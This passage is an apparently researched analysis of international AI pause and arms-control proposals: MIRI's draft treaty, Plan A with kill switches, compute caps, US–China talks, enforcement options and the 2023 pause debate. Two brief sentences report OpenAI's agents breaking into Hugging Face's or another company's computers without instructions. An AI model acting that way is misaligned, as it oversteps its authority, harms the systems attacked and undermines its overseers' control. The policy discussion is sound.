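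Polls suggest that the hostility goes further than that. The historian Niall Ferguson, a colleague of Koonin's at the Hoover Institution, cites a poll in which two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the rapid development of AI and 76 percent wanted regulation. In another poll, two-thirds of people aged 18 to 29 preferred a slower pace. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to say so, and support might fall if a limit delayed a treatment or closed a local employer.

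MIRI's draft would lessen this drawback, since it permits existing models and research on specific applications. But Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last decades, and Koonin's argument gets stronger the longer voters have to wait.

Koonin would accept narrower agreements where a ban gives up little of value. His examples are bans on using AI to design biological or chemical weapons, on using it to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons, and on lethal weapons with no meaningful human control. These bans would restrict how states use AI but leave them free to train models of any size, which is consistent with Koonin's wish for the United States to stay ahead. He calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication".

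### Détente with China, or a coalition without it

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, starts from much the same rivalry but reaches the opposite conclusion. He wants the United States and China to negotiate an AI arms control agreement while they are the only two countries at the frontier. They could then use that position to keep others from obtaining models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which is exceptionally good at finding security flaws.

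Ferguson's main argument is that China needs an agreement because it is behind. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States in nuclear forces. He thinks waiting that long would be too dangerous for China, since an American model that can break into almost any computer network gives Washington the means to strike first. Anthropic estimated that others would take 6 to 18 months to match Mythos.

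If China's leaders fear such an attack, they might act first. Ferguson thinks the obvious move would be to take control of Taiwan and TSMC's chip factories there. China might be able to do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving the United States to decide whether to resist by force.

Ferguson explains China's interest in an agreement better than America's. He argues that the United States cannot afford an arms race, because it has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024, and that its war with Iran exposed the limits of its power. American leaders could answer that being ahead is a reason to keep going. Chinese leaders might also hesitate, because a freeze would preserve the American lead that makes them feel vulnerable. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the idea of an agreement altogether in *Artificial Intelligence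 Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, starting from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power.

A third Hoover proposal, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), calls for a defensive coalition of the United States and its allies, which would not depend on China's agreement. Governments would test what the most advanced models could do in the hands of "the worst people in the world" and assess the risk of losing control of a model. They would then develop countermeasures with AI companies' help. A small core group would do the most sensitive work, a larger group would include countries that supply chips and other essentials, and a wider circle would include anyone else concerned about the risks.

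In the payoff table, this coalition would reduce the damage from facing a dangerous rival but would do little to stop the rival from racing. It might even encourage the rival to race. Zelikow and colleagues want the allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI, and China would have good reason to see that as a plan to win the race.

### A treaty that the United States and China would run

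Researchers have been drafting AI treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's draft is much more detailed, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. These are its main rules on training and chips:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars |
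| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, on site |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must place them in declared, monitored sites within 120 days |
| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice and approval |

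Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into larger sites and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body under the Council would keep the register of chips, run inspections and adjust the limits. It would probably have to adjust the limits straight away. Scher and colleagues set the limit of 10^24 FLOP slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer in December 2026 could match those models with about a tenth of the computation. The head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers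 approved it.

Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use, but members could stop renting to them too. These restrictions would give countries a reason to join. Taiwan is a special case, since it makes most AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement with the IAEA, which inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States.

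If one member suspected another of cheating, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order a short-notice inspection, and the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could require the state to give up chips, call for sanctions against it, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes.

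These procedures would work much better against a small country than against China or the United States, the two countries that matter most. The council acts by consensus, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments everything the technical body learns and by protecting their own spying from interference. But in a dispute between the two, each would have to rely on its own evidence and decide alone what to do.

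A state could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but would first have to remove or disable its registered chip clusters and its advanced chip-making machines. A government leaving in order to race ahead on AI would be unlikely to do so willingly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted years of sanctions.

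### Plan A and the pause button

The AI Futures Project, which proposed the nine-month waiting period for American companies, has also written *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two powers' governments make a deal to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the policy Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without fear that the other will cut corners.

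*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* proposes a deal in which each government would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it did. If the deal collapsed, the United States and China would destroy the computing power they had added since signing, so that neither could use the years of cooperation to prepare to race ahead. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips. Or they could build new data centres in third countries, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. After a few years, a collapse would destroy most of the world's AI computing power, because newer chips would by then make up most of the total.

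Plan A assumes that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. The remaining 1 percent would still be about 200,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, enough for seven simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

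The danger from hidden chips depends on how much computing power legal projects have. Under Plan A, legal projects continue in the open with far more of it, so a secret project would struggle to keep up. MIRI's draft caps legal training at 10^24 FLOP, so a secret project with 200,000 chips could soon be well ahead of everyone else. A full halt therefore requires a much more thorough search for hidden chips than a managed slowdown does.

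*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "pause button", a set of controls that could together stop all training above a chosen size. Some would be built into chips, such as caps on operations. Others would track chips and their buyers, or limit exports and production. Officials would lower the ceiling whenever a new model matched an earlier one's test results with less computation, so that the limit would not become outdated as training became more efficient. The paper does not assume that governments want a pause. It mostly describes how to carry one out, and explains less about why rivals would keep to it.

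| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Pause button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Stops | Continues more slowly, in the open | Stops above an adjustable ceiling |
| Who controls companies | Governments, under a joint technical body | Each government, with others checking | Governments, through licences, export controls and limits on chips |
| Main response to cheating | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Destroying chips added since the deal | Seizing chips and fining data centres |

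Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give either state a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also doubts that the system could work without trust, since both sides would have to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes. Plan A's kill switches partly answer his first point, because a state that left would lose most of its newer chips. They do not help with the second, since somebody has to build the switches and convince both sides that they work.

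### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The United States and China have discussed AI for years, mostly unofficially. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. The two have also produced reports on what each side means by common AI terms. In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that only a human should be able to launch a nuclear strike, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*.

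Official contacts went further in September 2026. Shortly before Xi visited Washington, American and Chinese negotiators discussed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threatened national security, despite American accusations that China had stolen AI technology (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After the summit, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

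The Chinese and US governments promised to "exchange views" but did not announce any limit on training or any inspections. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating. The leaders also agreed to improve communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

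Eight weeks later, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. For Washington, export controls have an advantage over a treaty because they slow China without slowing American companies. The United States could also offer to relax them in return for inspections. But China may conclude that the United States wants to keep it behind no matter what China agrees to.

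China's rules do not limit the size of training runs. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, but exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public. China has called for international governance of AI while opposing exclusive blocs and technological barriers that keep other countries from developing it. MIRI's rule against selling chips to non-members would be hard to reconcile with that position, although China might find the rule more acceptable because it would be one of the two governments deciding who could join.

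The United Nations has so far created only forums for discussing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue among governments, neither of which can inspect a data centre or bind a state. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had supported an AI agency modelled on the IAEA in 2023, but the United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. That same week, President Trump offered to develop an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, but this would not let anyone inspect AI itself.

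### What a state could do about a violation

Before responding to apparent cheating, a state would have to be sure it was real. Suppose a rival cheats in one year out of 20, and monitoring raises an alarm in 90 percent of the years when it cheats and 10 percent of the years when it does not. In 1,000 such years there would be 45 true alarms and 95 false ones. Only about a third of alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after a single alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had not cheated. An alarm confirmed by a second, independent check of equal accuracy would be real about 81 percent of the time.

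The incident channel announced in September could help, for example, if an American model attacked a Chinese power company the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate. A quick explanation would give them a reason to investigate before they retaliated, though it would not prove that the attack was an accident.

The mildest response to proven cheating is to stop complying too. Detection deters cheating in the payoff table because the other state can respond this way, without anyone's permission. But this response ends the agreement, so a state might overlook small violations to preserve the rest of it. Sanctions can punish cheating without ending the agreement, but they invite retaliation. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China cut exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products, and American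 officials were still trying to restore supplies at the 2026 summit, as Wu reports.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could restrain an AI race even without a treaty, because a state that made a bid for dominance would expect its rivals to wreck the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual destruction that deterred nuclear war, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*. The United States and Israel reportedly carried out this kind of sabotage around 2010, when they used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges.

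The analogy with nuclear deterrence has weaknesses. Everyone can tell when a nuclear missile has hit a city, but a state may not know how close its rival is to a decisive model, and so may strike too early or too late. The rival can also copy its model to other sites. The threat of a strike encourages both sides to hide and protect their data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

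MIRI's draft would let members use military force as a last resort if they published their reasons, targeted only AI development and stopped when the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a country that had never joined would not have made that promise. The draft justifies early strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Few governments would accept that a training run was an armed attack, or even an imminent one.

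Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran had no nuclear weapons, yet Ferguson describes how it closed the Strait of Hormuz in the war of 2026 with threats and a few drone attacks, and the United States could not reopen it without unacceptable losses. China has nuclear weapons and far more ways to retaliate. An American president might order strikes on a data centre in a small country, but a threat to bomb one outside Beijing would be hard to believe, and carrying it out could start the kind of war that the treaty was supposed to make less likely.

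Kill switches and data centres abroad are attempts to give China and the United States a response to violations that they could realistically use. These measures would be much safer than missiles, but they would also give each country leverage over the other's economy. In a crisis over Taiwan, either government might be tempted to switch off the other's chips even if neither had broken the AI agreement. Chinese and American leaders would have to decide whether they feared that risk more than an unrestrained AI race.

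## The debate over whether a pause is practical

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked AI companies to stop training larger models for six months. None did, and people still disagree about whether this was because a pause was impossible or because hardly anyone tried.

### The open letter and the first replies

In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The institute wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and it wanted all the main developers to take part. If the companies did not agree to a pause quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

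More than 1,100 people signed the open letter at first, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) from Mila, the research institute he founded. The total later passed 30,000.

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Within days, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on training computation. The institute also said that the pause would affect only a handful of developers and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up.

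Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, called the proposal a terrible idea. He saw no realistic way to stop every team from training larger models unless governments intervened, and he opposed that too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accepted rules for products that reach the public but not for research and development. Sam Altman complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

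Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an air strike.

Musk incorporated an AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed the pause letter. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training a model called Gemini. Outside researchers later estimated that training the largest version took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-4. A pause would therefore probably have interrupted at least one large run, even though OpenAI had none under way.

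### Five positions

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good they can, hosted a debate about pausing AI, which Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarises. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, but the organisers found nobody to defend that pause. Alexander describes the letter as a compromise that people signed to show support for stronger or more specific plans.

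He sorted the participants' views into five positions. Most of them have a close equivalent in the proposals of 2026.

| Position in 2023 | What it meant | Closest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Stop now for six months or so | None |
| Surgical pause | Stop briefly, just before AI becomes dangerous | Amodei's pacing plan |
| Regulatory pause | Stop until a regulator is ready | The Sanders–Casar bill |
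| Total stop | Stop everywhere, for as long as possible | MIRI's draft treaty |
| No pause | Continue at the current speed | The White House's position |

David Manheim, who argued for a regulatory pause, later concluded that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions, not their values. People who expected AI to be safe opposed a pause, while most others were open to evidence that a particular system was safe. Three years of events have since tested some of those predictions.

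### Whether a pause would end in a sudden jump

The most technical objection to a pause is that it would create a "hardware overhang". Chip makers would keep improving their products while nobody trained larger models. When the pause ended, developers could use all the new hardware at once, and AI would improve in one large jump instead of many small steps. Researchers would lose the chance to find problems in slightly weaker models before stronger ones were built.

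Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, estimated the size of the jump from the price of graphics chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. After t years it therefore grows by a factor of

2^(t/2.5),

which is 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty.

For a six-month pause, the same formula gives only 1.15. But companies also buy more chips each year, and researchers keep finding better methods. The table adds these two effects. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, and the estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of six each year.

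| Length of pause | Cheaper chips only | Total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year | Methods also improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 1.6 times | 3.9 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 15 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 6.3 times | 225 times |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, because developers can test some methods only with large runs, which the pause would forbid. Even at these rates, AI would only catch up with where it would have been without the pause, and the danger is that it would get there suddenly.

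In December 2023 the research group AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in other technologies. Its paper, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, draws on several hundred graphs of technical progress and reports no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but never quite returned to the earlier trend.

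AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare: governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers move to other fields, and chip makers improve their products more slowly if they lose a major customer. However, few of the technologies in the graphs had gone through a legal ban that later ended, so the search provides little evidence about what would happen after such a ban.

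The argument about lost customers depends on what kind of pause governments choose. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, companies could not train large models but could still serve customers, so they might keep buying chips at nearly the same rate. That would make an overhang more likely than under MIRI's draft, which also restricts research on better chips. Governments could lift a limit in steps, but Belrose expected political pressure to make the end of a pause hasty or haphazard.

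Her comparison assumed that AI would improve gradually if nobody interfered, which now looks doubtful. Cotra and colleagues found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell about seven times as fast after early 2026 as before, even though there had been no pause. Capability scores accelerated less, so this was not the sudden jump that Belrose feared. But if progress can speed up sharply without a pause, a pause that risks one jump later is less clearly a mistake.

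### Whether only careful developers would stop

A voluntary pause slows the companies that agree to it and lets the others catch up. Belrose makes a version of this objection, arguing that the least cautious researchers would also move to employers in countries without a pause, and that those countries' governments would invest more to exploit the opportunity.

The surgical pause was partly an answer to the objection that pausing would let less careful developers take the lead. Alexander explains that if the careful developers are two years ahead, they can stop for just under two years and still finish first. But to time the pause this way, they need to know when AI is about to become dangerous and how far ahead they are, and they may not know either.

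The Future of Life Institute was probably right in 2023 that a six-month pause was too short for others to catch up. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was among the first models from another company to match GPT-4, and it came out a year later. But by September 2026, Amodei thought the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. A company that paused alone for six months now could lose its lead.

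Losing the lead matters less if the winner's AI is likely to ruin everyone. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, examined this with simple models, including one in which two developers race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly everything. Without safety work, AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and another 7 percent chance of leaving the world stuck with a mediocre future. The second developer does no safety work and has a 5 percent chance of spoiling an otherwise good outcome. If the first developer also races, each is equally likely to win. If the first developer works only on safety, the second is certain to win but gets half the benefit of that work.

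A simplified calculation counts the best future as 100 and every other outcome as 0. Racing is then worth about

0.5 × 86 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 86 ≈ 84

to the first developer, while working on safety is worth about

0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 86) ≈ 88.

So the first developer should let its rival win, even though the rival is reckless and AGI is fairly safe. But racing would be better if the rival used less than about a sixth of the safety work. Grace claims only that the case for racing is much less obvious than people assume, not that her models are realistic. The models also suggest that a company that slows down should publish its safety research, as the AI Futures Project would require.

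Caution can also be in a company's financial interest. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), David Sacks told Amodei and Altman in September 2026 to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, and noted that they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If courts awarded such damages, even a reckless company would have a reason to stop. But the threat would deter only companies that the courts can reach and that expect to survive the accident.

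### Whether pessimism fulfils itself

Grace published her essay three months before the open letter, when many people who worried about AI considered slowing it down too unrealistic to discuss. She found this strange, because some of the same people hoped to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. They saw the obstacles to that project as problems to solve but took the obstacles to slowing down as reasons to give up, which she called a "can't do attitude".

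Her evidence was that people often leave valuable technologies undeveloped. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists in many countries avoid cloning people, even though no treaty covers them all. Progress can be slow even without a ban. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939.

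These cases show that commercial pressure can be resisted, but AI is a harder case than most. Few companies were competing to clone people, and neglect delayed the development of penicillin. Several of the world's richest companies are now racing to build better AI.

Pessimism about a pause can cause it to fail when each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other. In the second payoff table for rival states, for example, each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to. An American official who keeps saying that China will never agree makes racing look sensible to both governments. But if the danger is negligible, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, and optimism would not help.

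Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, would have welcomed a ban on training larger models even without signs that it would be enforced internationally, because it would show other countries how seriously the government took the threat. He had very little confidence in this view, and he was more doubtful about a pause by executive order that the next president would probably cancel.

Others expected that campaigning for slower AI would do harm. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who predicted that regulation would fail because voters, businesses and politicians like technology. He also predicted that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies. This second prediction was largely wrong. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to help create the means to slow their own work.

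### Who would control the power to stop

Belrose opposed even an effective pause, because a world authority strong enough to enforce one might become a permanent tyranny. In the same debate, Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher of the same surname) warned that a temporary pause could last indefinitely. Germany, for example, began a three-month suspension of some nuclear power plants in 2011 and ended up closing all of them. Barnett put the chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at 10 to 50 percent.

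Barnett thought that governments could maintain such a ban only by watching more and more people, because training gets cheaper every year. Alexander thought it was silly to worry about a world dictatorship. He argued that treaties usually fail because states do not sign them or do not keep them, and that people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it affected their laptops and gaming computers.

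The surveillance a pause needs depends mostly on its length. Inspectors looking for runs of 10^26 FLOP could begin with the owners of large data centres. But if the computation needed for the same capability falls sixfold a year, 16 H100s could match such a run after about four years. A one-year pause could therefore leave ordinary computer users unmonitored, while a ban lasting decades would probably involve the monitoring that Barnett feared. MIRI's draft treaty already includes monitoring of researchers.

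Barnett listed the 2014 US moratorium on gain-of-function research among those that governments soon lifted. That example has become more worrying since he wrote, because in 2026 the US government banned funding for much of that research.

A government can also misuse emergency powers at home. In June 2026, officials needed no new law to impose export controls on two Anthropic models. An emergency statute could make such actions more common, but it could also restrain officials by requiring hearings, written findings and time limits, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act did.

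Doing nothing could also concentrate power. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, argued that AI does this by default, because dictators and companies can use it to replace people who might disobey them. He favoured rules that helped small developers catch up, and opposed those that left AI to a few supposedly safe corporations. A strict licensing system could easily leave AI to a few corporations, since large companies can best afford the paperwork.

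### How positions changed by late 2026

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not call for a pause.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 800 people signed at first, including Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The chief executives of the leading AI companies did not sign.

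The newly proposed ban on superintelligence had no fixed length, so critics could not object that six months was too short to be useful. But it was harder to turn into law. A regulator can count the operations in a training run, but nobody knows how to tell in advance which run will produce a superintelligence. Opponents of superintelligence could also keep the ban in place indefinitely by disputing that scientists had reached agreement.

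The company heads changed their position in September 2026. Amodei, who wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, called for slower development on 12 September, and Musk and Altman agreed the same day. Altman also said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, NPR reported. Google's leaders also supported a coordinated slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

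President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He called the warnings exaggerated, blamed unnamed "negative forces", and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, pointed out that Trump's wish to leave AI unchanged contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

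On 29 September Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. He also announced a voluntary accord with company leaders that would include internal and external reviews (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The industry was also divided. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger of runaway AI and emphasised each company's responsibility for its own products.

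Most Americans were already on the side of slowing down. The table gives the results of three polls from 2026.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | – | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the May figures from YouGov (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the September poll, which surveyed 2,140 adults in the weeks after Amodei's essay. The three polls do not show a clear rise in concern over the year, although their wording differs, which makes small changes hard to judge.

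The gap between the parties may have widened. In another YouGov poll, taken at the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. Some Republicans may have followed Trump, though the wider gap could also come from comparing polls by different pollsters.

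CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In Ortutay and Sanders's poll, about eight in ten called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. About four in ten trusted neither party on AI, so neither party could count on the issue to win votes.

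### Which predictions of 2023 held

OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days in 2026, and Anthropic postponed a pretraining run by at least six weeks, so the claim that "no one would do it" was too strong. But no group of competitors has stopped together, so Ng's prediction that a joint pause would take government action has held so far.

Grace had guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most important heads of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown. That guess got a partial test in September 2026, when several of them were convinced. The results by December were short delays, outside evaluators and a voluntary accord. Persuading these leaders was evidently not enough while each still feared the others, but her guess may still prove right if the remaining leaders join and the government removes the antitrust risk.

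Each side was partly right in the debate's main disagreement about safety research. Belrose argued that, despite some good work, this research would stall during a pause because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. Amodei agrees that the models of 2023 were too weak for extra time to have helped much. But Belrose also thought the research was going well, and found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, meaning more inclined to do what people want. Three years later, however, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers without instructions to do so.

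Her predictions about evasion look better. She expected developers under a pause to rent hardware in other countries and to build efficient models that fell outside the legal definition. Chinese companies did rent foreign chips to get around American export controls. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the 10^26 threshold in several laws, although there is no sign that the company intended this.

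The letter's failure to bring about a pause is poor evidence that a pause was impossible. No government tried to impose a moratorium in 2023, so nobody learned whether inspectors could have enforced one. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, equivalent to running 6,000 H100s for 100 days. Only a few companies then had that much hardware, and a government could have identified them by asking Nvidia.

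The same pause would be almost impossible to enforce now. If the computation needed has fallen sixfold a year since March 2023, training a model as capable as GPT-4 would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in 100 days. The computation needed is probably higher, because many new methods help large runs more than small ones. But anyone can download models that outperform GPT-4, and no inspector could collect all the copies. A government that wanted a pause in December 2026 would have to set the limit near the current frontier, where a run still takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.
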